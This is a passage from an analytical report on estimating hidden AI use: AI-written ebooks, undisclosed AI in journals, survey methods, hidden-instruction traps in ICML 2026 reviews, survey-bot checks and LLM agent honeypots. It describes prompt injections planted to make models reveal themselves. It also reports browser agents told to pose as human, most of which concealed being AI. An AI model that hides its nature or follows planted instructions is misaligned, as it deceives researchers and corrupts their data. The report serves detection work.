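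| Share | 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024, over 60% in 2025 | 20.0%, or 37.1% with light AI text | 77% |

### Why 60% and 20% can both be right

The estimates differ partly because the 60% covers ebooks released in late 2025, while the 20% pools more than three years of novels. The AI share in Reimers and Waldfogel's data was near zero until the end of 2022, then reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. If it rose steadily within each year, about 40% of ebooks released in those three years contained AI text.

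The studies also scanned different amounts of text and used different thresholds, but these two differences roughly cancel out. A preview misses AI text later in a book, while counting any AI text flags more books than requiring 25%. Chakrabarty and colleagues publish enough detail to estimate the net effect. They found more than 10% AI text in 24.9% of the novels and more than 50% in 15.0%. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, adds that nearly 1,000 were more than 90% AI. If AI passages are scattered at random through each book and a preview covers about three passages, the economists' method would flag about 22% of these novels. If authors instead use AI for whole chapters, it would flag about 15%. Both figures are close to 20% and far below 40%, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from which books each study covered.

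The estimates cover different genres. Reimers and Waldfogel found the lowest AI shares in romance, general fiction, comics, children's books and LGBTQ+ books, and the highest in travel, computing and business. A sample of novels should therefore contain less AI text than a sample of all ebooks.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also excluded books that barely sell, dropping any title whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million (the best-selling book has rank 1). Many AI books are near or beyond that cutoff. Among the economists' books with a sales rank in April 2026, the typical rank was about 1.3 million for AI books and 890,000 for human ones. Around four in ten of all the titles they sampled had no rank, because nobody had bought a copy recently. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of new titles contain AI text, and that the filter keeps 70% of the human titles and 35% of the AI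 ones. The measured AI share would then be 25%. The filter makes sense in a study of sales, but because of it, the 20% is not the AI share of novels uploaded to Amazon.

Originality.ai's 77% is fairly consistent with the economists' trend, because it covers only late 2025, when the share for all ebooks had already passed 60%, and self-help is one of the categories with more AI writing. Rogelberg reports that the company later flagged 63% of more than 2,000 religion books, and religion ranks near the middle of the economists' categories. The four-star minimum may have lowered the 77% by excluding books without reviews, and some of the human-written books were reprints of old classics, which also lowers it. But PPC Land describes no test of the detector on books from before ChatGPT, so false positives may account for part of the figure.

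### Errors that remain in the scans

None of the three studies applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. False positives are a minor concern for the economists, because Pangram flagged almost none of the books from 2020 to 2022. Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned no books from before 2023 and quote Pangram's own error rates of 0.04% for false positives and 0.14% for misses.

Even a false positive rate of 0.04% matters, because a single flagged passage puts a novel in the "light" group. If each novel has 200 passages, about 8% of entirely human novels would have at least one false flag, and roughly five of the 17.1 percentage points in the light group would be false. The real number is probably smaller, because books with no flagged passages took nearly all the sales in early 2023. The 20% estimate for substantially AI novels is much safer, because a human novel of that length would need more than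 50 false flags to be counted. That is very unlikely unless the detector consistently mistakes its author's style for AI.

Missed AI text is harder to rule out. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading detectors caught 97% of the literary prose that models wrote from a prompt, but only 3% of the prose from a model further trained on one author's books. If a tenth of AI-written books came from models trained this way, a flag rate of 60% would mean that about 68% of books were AI-written.

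Reimers and Waldfogel have a check that doesn't depend on a detector. By their count, releases rose from about 100,000 ebooks a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If human authors kept publishing at the 2022 rate and AI accounts for everything else, the AI share is

(300,000 − 100,000) / 300,000 ≈ 67%,

which is close to the detected share. The number of books that Pangram classed as human also stayed about the same. If the detector were missing most AI books, that number should have grown.

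Release growth and detected AI share agree less well within individual categories. Romance had 3.1 times as many releases in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022, which implies an AI share of about two-thirds, yet its detected share is the fourth lowest. Business books have the third-highest detected share, but their releases grew only 1.6-fold. The two measures may be compatible, because the AI shares are averages over three years and the growth figures compare single months. Human authors may also have written more romance and fewer business books. But the same pattern would appear if the detector missed much of the AI text in romance, and then the 20% for genre fiction would be too low.

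### Tests that would settle the gap

Both teams could test these explanations with data they already hold. Reimers and Waldfogel could recalculate their AI share for fiction titles that rank better than 1.5 million, and Chakrabarty and colleagues could run Pangram on only the first 1,000 words of each novel. If the two shares agreed for books from the same months, the choice of books would explain the gap; otherwise, the likely cause would be the detector version or the sampling.

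Settling the true level would require drawing one random sample of new titles, including those that never sell, and scanning the full texts with two detectors of different designs. The same detectors would also have to score books from before 2022 and novels that people had drafted with current models and then revised. Scanning full texts takes so much computing that Chakrabarty and colleagues limited their sample to 15,000 novels.

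### Weighting books by sales

Novels with substantial AI text made up 20.0% of titles but 12.1% of unit sales and 11.3% of revenue, counting pre-orders and the first 90 days after release. They made up 10% of the top-selling 5% of novels. Weighting by sales lowers the share by a larger proportion when the definition of an AI book is stricter. Novels with more than 10% AI text made up 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales, while those with more than 50% made up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales. Novels with light AI text had similar shares of titles (17.1%) and sales (16.2%).

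The 12.1% is an average over several years and understates how often readers buying new self-published fiction in 2026 encountered substantial AI text. Novels with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. The sales data also don't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, so the share among books people read could differ.

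Reimers and Waldfogel have no sales figures, so they use the number of customer ratings instead. They estimate that AI books receive about 61% fewer ratings than human books from the same category and month. If sales followed the same pattern, AI books making up 60% of releases would account for about 37% of sales. The gap between those two shares is much narrower than on Deezer, where AI tracks' share of streams is a small fraction of their share of deliveries.

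### What Amazon asks and what it publishes

Amazon introduced its declaration rule after months of discussions with the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, according to the Guild's *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*. Amazon KDP's current *Content Guidelines* apply the rule to new books and to edited books that authors republish. They count text that an AI tool created as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", but exempt a human draft that an AI tool refined.

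A detector can't apply this distinction, because it scores only the finished text and can't tell who wrote the first draft. It also can't detect an AI-made cover on a human-written novel, which the rule requires the author to declare. The three estimates therefore show how much AI writing reaches buyers without a notice, but not how many authors break the rule. Amazon doesn't pass the declarations on to buyers, and none of the 14,419 novels carried a notice saying whether it contained AI text.

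Entangled Text's archived copies show that Amazon did not tighten the rule in 2026, contrary to some reports. Amazon did lower the upload limit on September 21, from ten new titles a week to two per format. Holloway notes that Amazon's only stated aim was a "positive publishing experience for all authors". The cap probably won't reduce the AI share much, because it still allows 104 ebooks a year, while the most prolific AI users in the novel study published dozens. In Originality.ai's sample, only 29 of the 773 authors published more than one book in three months.

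Amazon disputes an outside estimate that releases tripled. FlowingData quotes a New York Times article in which Amazon said its internal metrics did not show this increase, but declined to share them. In 2023, when it set a limit of three new titles a day, the company said it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers", according to Publishers Weekly. The disagreement also affects estimates of human-written releases. If releases had grown by only half, to 150,000 a month, and 60% of them contained AI text, human-written releases would have fallen from 100,000 a month to 60,000, whereas the economists conclude that they held steady.

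Amazon could be right about the growth. The economists took their totals from Amazon's search page, which rounds large results to the nearest 10,000 and gave such odd totals for May 2024 that they excluded that month. A search for old titles may also omit books that Amazon or their authors have since removed, which would make the early totals too low. Total registrations of ISBNs, the book trade's identification numbers, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, but self-published registrations rose by 38.7% in 2025 to more than 3.5 million. Many ebooks have no ISBN, so these figures are not enough to show whether Amazon is right.

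Amazon could settle the disagreement between these estimates by publishing the number of new titles each month and the share whose authors declared AI text. It holds both figures, and publishing them would not identify any author. The declared share would be a minimum for the true share, since some authors conceal their use. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose it. Concealment also carries a risk. The same article reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel, citing undisclosed AI use.

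Kobo, a smaller rival of Amazon, reported that its self-publishing service rejected almost half of the books submitted in 2025 because of AI use (Lopes, 2026, *Kobo rejeita centenas de milhares de livros*). This rate measures enforcement, so it depends on Kobo's rules and its mistakes in applying them. But because it is a share of submissions, readers can at least compare it with next year's figure.

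### Readers' suspicions

Reader reviews offer evidence that doesn't depend on an AI-text detector. Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked a sample by hand. Of these reviews, 38 (4.4%) made the accusation clearly enough to count. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, where all 13 accusations were about three titles, and below 6% in every other category.

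Of the 38 reviews, two falsely accused books published before ChatGPT, another two did not mention AI authorship, and seven more gave no evidence for the accusation. Readers also seem to blame AI more readily when a book is about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books on AI subjects also alleged AI authorship, compared with 4.4% of those for non-technical books. Part of this gap may exist because books about AI contain more AI-written text, which Dibia did not measure.

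The 4.4% is also a share of critical reviews, so it can't be compared directly with a share of books. Of the 71 bestsellers that had any critical reviews, 20 (28%) had at least one that the model counted as an accusation. Neither number estimates how common AI-written books are, because bestsellers are unusual books and many readers either don't recognise AI writing or don't mention it. The model flagged only two reviews of motivational self-help bestsellers, and neither mentioned AI authorship, so that category had no real accusations, although Originality.ai flagged 77% of new books on a similar subject.

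Reviews are stronger evidence of AI use when several readers independently make the accusation and point to something concrete. Eight books had two or more accusing reviews, and for four of them reviewers cited evidence such as AI-generated pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Running a detector on those eight books would be a useful comparison, because readers and detectors make mistakes for different reasons. Most AI books have too few readers to get several such reviews. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, AI books averaged 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for human books, although the human books had been on sale longer on average.

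## Asking people, and comparing their answers with what is found

Amazon keeps its authors' AI declarations to itself, but scientific journals usually print theirs in the paper, where anyone can count them. A researcher who also has an independent estimate of AI use in the same papers can work out how much of it went undeclared:

undisclosed share of AI use = 1 − (declared share / estimated share).

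If 20% of a journal's articles contain AI text and 2% carry a declaration, 90% of the articles with AI text don't disclose it. This calculation assumes that both shares cover the same articles and the same kinds of AI use, which is rarely quite true.

### Declarations and detector results for the same articles

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, compared disclosed with detected AI use article by article. They collected 7,251 articles that the medical journal JAMA Network Open published from January 2022 to March 2025, searched the acknowledgments for the names of AI models, and ran Originality.ai's detector on the text. The journal's policy is that authors should disclose AI use.

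| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing help declared | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Nothing declared | 189 | 7,047 | 7,236 |
| All articles | 195 | 7,056 | 7,251 |

Six of the 195 flagged articles (3.1%) declared AI use. AI text the detector missed wouldn't change this figure much if it misses declared and undeclared use equally often. False positives would change it more. The detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles in the months before ChatGPT's release. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the whole collection, about 73 of the 195 flags would be false, and the declared share would rise to about 5%.

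The detector flagged six of the 15 articles whose authors admitted using AI. Wolfrath and colleagues did not treat this 40% as the detector's sensitivity, because 15 articles are too few and some authors may have used AI for less than 10% of the text, which is below the level the detector is meant to flag. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale used a detector to scan 46,500 abstracts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. In 2024 the detector found AI text in 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. Its false positive rate was only 0.22% on abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release.

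The detector could not tell generated text from text that AI had translated or edited, a distinction that declaration rules often make. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) for its meetings require disclosure when AI produces new text. Under such a rule, as under Amazon's, a detector can flag an AI-polished draft that needed no declaration, so part of any gap between the detected and declared shares would not be concealment.

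The figure for reviewers is easier to interpret. The journals banned AI in peer review in late 2023, so a reviewer who declared using it would be admitting to breaking the rules. At the false-positive rate measured on old comments, about two of the 348 comments flagged in 2024 would have been flagged wrongly. The ban reduced flagged comments only briefly. They fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter it took effect, a drop of about 26%, although Evanko and Di Natale describe it as more than half. The number then began rising again.

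### How the form changes the declared share

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found an even wider gap. In highly ranked journals, 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 acknowledged AI writing help, although about 70% of the journals they studied had AI policies. The declared share rose to 0.43% by early 2025. They divided their estimate of AI content by this share and got about 40, which they interpret as one declaration for every 40 papers with signs of AI.

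The ratio compares a proportion of AI content, estimated at about 17%, with a proportion of papers, 0.43%. If AI had touched 52% of papers, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for biomedical research in 2024, the ratio would be about 120 to one. But He and Bu probably missed some declarations, which would make the ratio too high, because they counted those in the methods and acknowledgments sections, while many journals want them in a separate statement before the references.

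Elsevier is one publisher that asks for a separate statement. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counts declarations anywhere outside the reference list and finds them in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Most come from a single publisher, and the study concludes that the share largely reflects where authors are asked to declare.

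The declared share is far higher at two computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found declarations in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to declare AI use in a separate section, and EMNLP asked about it on its checklist. Computer scientists may also be more willing to admit AI use, and the papers are more recent than most of He and Bu's. Still, differences in honesty alone can't explain a range from 0.1% to 64%.

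Even when a large share of papers include declarations of AI use, those declarations may be inaccurate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. It says that a model helped only with language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. Nobody wrote it to describe a particular paper, though it may be true of some of the 95.

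### Rules that ask for different things

Authors also have to guess what to declare. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95, and opinions varied widely. Respondents thought disclosure was most necessary for generating synthetic data (4.02) and rarely necessary for editing a paper's language. The pattern in actual declarations is the opposite, with editing in 96.5% of the ICLR statements and synthetic data in 2.1%, though researchers probably use AI for editing far more often.

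Some users don't know they have anything to disclose. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026) points out that companies have built AI into ordinary word processors and search tools so smoothly that authors may not notice it. It also asks whether someone who finds papers with Google's AI search tool must disclose that, since users of the older Google Scholar don't have to.

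Social media platforms differ even more. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined 40 of them and found that just over two-thirds, or about 27, have explicit rules on AI material. The rest rely on their general content rules. The platforms use so many terms for AI material that the researchers had to search for a broad list of AI-related words and pick out the relevant passages by hand. Most of the explicit rules deal with disclosure or with material that would break the rules anyway, while those of a smaller group, mainly sites for creative work and knowledge-sharing, cover ownership and payment.

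Where the law doesn't require labels, two platforms could have the same amount of AI content but very different declared shares if one asks users to declare realistic AI video and the other asks them to declare any use of AI. To compare the platforms, a researcher would have to apply one definition to a sample of posts from both and count how many of the posts that meet it carry a label.

### The penalty for disclosing

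He and Bu suggest that authors fear editors and reviewers will think less of a paper that admits AI use. They did not survey authors, so this is a conjecture, although Times Higher Education put it in a headline, *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, objects to their description of authors as taking a "cautious approach". "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. But Glynn also blames rules that exempt "light editing" without defining it. An author who relied on such an exemption in good faith has not lied.

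A 2026 experiment described by Mohapatra and Pruthi suggests that the penalty depends on what the author admits. Readers rated research abstracts that carried different disclosures. Abstracts written by a person and edited by AI received the highest ratings for clarity, while fully AI-written ones scored lowest on quality and trust. When there was no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from. Authors therefore have a reason to declare editing and omit anything more, which fits the pattern in the ICLR statements. Some authors have another reason not to disclose, since admitting to AI translation can reveal to reviewers that they are not native English speakers.

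The cancer journals offer weaker evidence of a penalty. Their editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it had detected AI text, wherever its authors worked. The higher rejection rate was associated with AI text, not with disclosure, and the editors may have been rejecting weak papers.

Failing to disclose AI use seems to carry little risk. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three papers that Munger reviewed for journals that require authors to declare AI use. Munger judged all three to be largely or substantially AI-generated, with the declaration missing or incomplete, and all three editors declined to act. Three papers is a small sample, and Munger relied on his own judgment to identify AI prose, but authors who expect the same response have little reason to disclose their AI use.

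### Direct questions

People admit in surveys to AI use that they leave out of their papers. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of the journal authors surveyed by Oxford University Press do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 chatbot users (62%) said they had concealed their use from somebody.

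Such answers probably understate concealment among respondents, since people who hide AI use from an editor may also hide it from a researcher. Respondents may also differ from non-respondents, and the 62% covers only people who already used chatbots. Two survey designs address the fear of exposure by making it impossible to learn any one person's answer.

### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for questions on subjects such as tax evasion. In a common version, each respondent privately rolls a die. Suppose 1,000 students face the question "Did you use AI on your last essay without permission?" Those who roll a one must answer "yes", those who roll a six must answer "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. The researcher never sees the die, so a "yes" may mean only that the student rolled a one. Across the whole group, however,

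share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6 × true share).

If 30% answer "yes", the true share is (30% − 16.7%) / 66.7%, or 20%.

The protection is considerable but incomplete. In this example, a student who answers "yes" has a 56% chance of having used AI, compared with 20% for a student picked at random. The design also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 students, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so matching that precision takes almost three times as many students.

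The method works only if people answer as the die roll instructs. Some will refuse to say "yes" when they have done nothing wrong, and some AI users will say "no" whatever they roll. If one student in ten always answered "no", the share of "yes" answers would drop to 27% and the estimate to 15.5%. A "yes" share clearly below 16.7% would show that many students were not following the instructions, but smaller numbers would go unnoticed.

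*Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* describes Warner's original design, in which chance decides whether the respondent answers the question or its opposite, and a later one in which chance may replace the question with a harmless one. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, extend the idea to quantities, so a survey could ask how many essays a student wrote with AI. They argue that their method works especially well when a computer administers it, although respondents would then have to trust that the software doesn't record the random result.

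### List experiments

A list experiment asks respondents for a count instead of having them roll a die. Half of them, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and report how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI at work without telling my manager". If the first group averages 1.40 and the second 1.54, the difference of 0.14 means about 14% of people have done so.

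*Hidden Topics* (2026) gives two assumptions behind this method: the extra statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report the total truthfully. The three harmless statements must also be chosen carefully, because if all of them are true of someone who sees four statements, reporting "four" reveals the secret.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this design on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They asked 504 workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and gave 1,996 others a list experiment. Each worker in the second group answered two lists, only one of which included the AI statement, so everyone contributed to both sides of the comparison. The harmless statements, which the researchers had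 picked in two pilots, covered matters such as whether the worker had recently abandoned a study. Only about 5% of workers said that all three were true.

When asked directly, 11.3% of workers admitted using AI (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 14.3%). The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2% (9.7% to 18.7%). The gap of 2.9 points is too small to show that workers hid AI use when asked directly, but the test was also too weak to show that they were honest. The list experiment had four times as many people as the direct question and still gave a wider interval. It would have needed roughly ten times as many people as the direct question to match its precision.

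### What the chat logs showed

Sehgal and colleagues also had a record of what people did, which few surveys have. In an earlier study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. Of these, 425 later agreed to share their Prolific records, and 408 had records that overlapped with their chats. The researchers matched the two sets of records by time and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had helped with a submission. On a sample of 100, the model's judgments matched a human coder's 88% of the time.

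ChatGPT had helped 68.4% of these workers at least once. About 63% of workers in the general survey said they used ChatGPT weekly. Going by the logs, about 43% of workers (68.4% of 63%) would have used AI on a study, even if nobody else had. That is three times the list experiment's estimate and well above its upper limit.

The comparison is rough because the donors were experienced workers, with an average of about 1,750 submissions each in the data, and a single mislabelled submission would be enough to count someone as a user. Forgetting could also explain much of the gap, and so could workers not thinking of a quick question to ChatGPT as "help". A list experiment removes the fear of being caught, but it does not correct for forgetting or for how workers interpret "help".

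The rate is far lower when counted by submission instead of by worker. Workers had used ChatGPT on 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of those 7,100. Without these workers, the rate would have been 0.4%.

These figures leave out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the donors also used at least monthly. That lowers the estimate, but choosing weekly ChatGPT users raises it, and the researchers can't say which effect is larger. They also found almost no penalty for undisclosed use. The researchers who reviewed the assisted submissions approved 99.6% of them for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and visible instructions prohibiting AI.

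### When to ask and when to scan

Surveys are most useful for AI use that leaves no text behind. Scientists can report that a chatbot suggested a hypothesis, reviewed some code or found the papers they cite, but a detector can't identify any of this. The same problem arises when people use AI to answer online surveys. About half of the assisted Prolific submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, but the site's own detector screens only open-ended responses. Surveys can also separate translation from drafting, which the cancer journals' detector could not, and researchers can use them to ask why people didn't disclose their AI use.

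Surveys do worst when a few people account for most of the use. A survey counts each of the 21 heaviest Prolific users the same as someone who used ChatGPT on one submission in three years, and asking people to estimate their own totals relies on memory. Surveys are also poor at measuring rare behaviour. A list experiment with a margin of about 4.5 points, like the one on Prolific, can't distinguish a true share of 1% from zero. People who run scams with a chatbot are also unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

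## Planting tests: hidden instructions and honeypots

Surveys and detectors both work poorly when a behaviour is rare and people would deny it, so a planted test suits such cases better. The researcher places something that only the hidden behaviour will trigger, then counts the triggers. For example, a conference can hide text in a paper that instructs any AI model reading the file to use an unusual phrase. A reviewer who works unaided never sees the instruction and has almost no chance of writing the phrase, so nearly every review that contains it involved a model.

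### From triggers to a share

The test misses some AI use, because some models ignore the instruction and some reviewers rewrite what a model gives them. Its catch rate is the share of true cases that trigger it, the equivalent of a detector's sensitivity. Since false positives are close to zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula shrinks to

prevalence = trigger rate / catch rate.

Suppose that 12 of 1,000 reviews contain the planted phrase and that, in earlier trials, the test caught 40% of reviews involving a model. The estimated prevalence is 1.2% / 0.4, or 3%. About 30 reviews therefore involved a model, and the test missed about 18 of them.

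Twelve is a small count, consistent with a long-run trigger rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.1%, which puts the prevalence between 1.6% and 5.2%. An error in the catch rate can shift the estimate more. If the true catch rate were 80%, the prevalence would be 1.5%, and if it were 10%, the prevalence would be 12%. The trials therefore need to resemble real use. Organisers could ask 100 volunteers to write reviews with whatever AI tools they normally use, then count how many reviews contain the phrase. Uploading papers to a model and checking its replies shows only how often the model follows the hidden instruction, not what people do with the reply.

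### The ICML 2026 test

The best-documented planted test took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. Each reviewer followed either a strict policy, which prohibited any use of language models, or a permissive one, which let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Reviewers stated their preference beforehand, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one.

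*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked the strict policy. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a model to include both in its review. They then searched the reviews for the phrases. A person read every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

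The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, who wanted a test that did not depend on how people write. A detector that mistakes one person's style for AI writing may flag that person every time, but this test uses a pair of phrases picked at random, regardless of style. Suppose a human review contains eight of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both phrases picked for that paper are among the eight is about 1 in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the strict policy, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000, the same figure the organisers report. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about five of those reviews.

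The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had to review in return for submitting papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions.

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report the denominators and two other measures of AI use at the same conference. They ran Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews and surveyed reviewers anonymously after the process ended.

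| Evidence of AI use at ICML 2026 | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both planted phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 | 2.9% of about 34,000 |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written (reviewers assigned to a policy at random) | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |

In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. Dividing 1.5% by 80% gives about 1.9%, far below the 22.5% who admitted in the survey to using a model under the strict policy. The survey also left out everyone the test had caught. About 11,000 reviewers followed the strict policy, so the test caught roughly 4.6% of them. If 22.5% of the others used a model, the test caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who used one.

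The gap exists mostly because the 80% and the 22.5% concern different behaviour. The 80% applies when someone gives the PDF to a model and copies its reply. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a theorem or tidy a paragraph also breaks the strict policy, but is unlikely to end up with the planted phrases. So 1.9% is a reasonable minimum for reviews copied from a model, but weak evidence about wider use. Even as a measure of copying it is probably low, because the hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Pangram's 51.8% probably overcounts violations, because it includes lightly edited reviews and the strict policy tolerated ordinary grammar checkers.

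The planted phrases appeared about twice as often under the permissive policy, where they carried no penalty. The strict policy may have halved copying, but the difference could also arise because many reviewers had chosen their policy and because those who faced a penalty had more reason to edit a copied review.

### Traps in online surveys

The survey platforms Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) similarly prohibit workers from using AI or automated tools, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. A worker can break the rule by pasting in a chatbot's answers or by using an AI agent, a program that reads and fills in the survey by itself.

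The checks that researchers used before chatbots no longer stop a capable AI agent. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks, including questions written to expose machines. The result does not establish how many workers use such agents.

No single check reliably caught all nine agents that Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Each agent completed the same survey 40 times in early 2026. One hidden instruction caught five of the agents on every run and the other four on none. Traps that asked an agent to reveal its own instructions caught none. A tick-box that people can't see caught between 3% and 100% of runs, depending on the agent.

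This makes it hard to estimate prevalence from planted tests, because the catch rate depends on the mix of agents in use, which the researcher doesn't know. When 1.2% of survey responses trip the first trap, the prevalence of agents is 1.2% if every worker with an agent uses one of the five it catches, and 2.4% if half of them do. If most use the other four, it could be many times higher.

Asking directly about AI use can also work, at least for now. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested three commercial browser agents in February 2026 on surveys that included such a question. Gemini's agent refused all 90 attempts. Claude's agent completed 35 surveys and admitted AI use in 34, and Perplexity's completed 28 and admitted it in 27. In most of these runs, nobody had told the agent to avoid detection. Rilla and colleagues instructed nine agents to identify as human, and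 only one regularly disclosed AI use, in 40% of its runs. Asking directly is therefore much less likely to catch users who tell their agents to hide AI use.

### Audits by customers and test submissions

Anyone can buy survey answers, so a researcher doesn't need a platform's help to check whether it enforces its ban. Mystery shoppers test stores in the same way. Two studies bought answers from several platforms and reached different conclusions.

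*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its automated check flagged 11% to 16% of MTurk responses as coming from agents, and 1% or less on the other platforms. The flagged responses were low quality and looked like they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed them. Among verified people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed.

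The low figures come from an interested party. Prolific funded the first study and built its detection tool, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports. Westwood, who declined to take part, objects that outsiders can't check the tool. In a pilot, the tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones. This is good evidence that false positives are rare, and the low flag rates on most platforms confirm it. It is weaker evidence about misses, because the AI-completed surveys came from only five agents. Given the results from Rilla and colleagues, detecting those five gives little assurance that the tool would detect others.

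The high figures may overstate agent use because the control group took the tests in person. If the tests caught every agent, subtracting the control group's 2.4% would leave agent shares of about 4% to 40%. But people tested in person are probably more attentive than people working through surveys at home, and some may read English better. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an earlier investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money. If such people often fail the tests, the true agent shares are lower. Verified participants recruited through the same platforms would make a better control.

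Neither study is mainly about people who paste in chatbot answers, but Xu and Malkin looked for them on Prolific and MTurk in mid-2025. They recorded copying and pasting, asked workers about AI use, and flagged 8% of workers on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had about 50 people, and they couldn't confirm who had used a model. Both kinds of study found far more of a problem on MTurk, so a customer could use that ranking to choose a platform without trusting any of the percentages.

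An auditor can also send a host material that breaks its rule and measure how much the host catches. Suppose a platform labels 2% of its uploads as AI-made. Auditors post 200 undeclared AI-made items, and the platform labels 50. This 25% catch rate implies that about 8% of uploads are AI-made, with a range of roughly 6.5% to 10.5% because there are few test items. The auditors should post human-made items as well. If the platform wrongly labels 1% of those, the estimate falls to (2 − 1) / (25 − 1), or about 4%. Hosts publish enforcement counts, and this kind of audit converts them into estimates of prevalence. It works only if the test items resemble what other users upload. It may also break the host's terms of use, which is why auditors want legal protection.

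### Honeypot servers

Computer-security researchers have long run honeypots, decoy servers that no legitimate user has a reason to visit. Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted them in *LLM Agent Honeypot* to look for attacks by autonomous AI agents. Their decoys returned text containing instructions meant for a language model. Ordinary attack scripts can't follow such instructions, and people need several seconds to read them and type a reply, while the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. The researchers counted a visitor that followed the instructions as a potential AI agent, and one that also answered quickly as a confirmed AI agent.

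In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential AI agents. One visitor followed the hidden instructions but was probably a person, because they often took more than ten seconds between commands.

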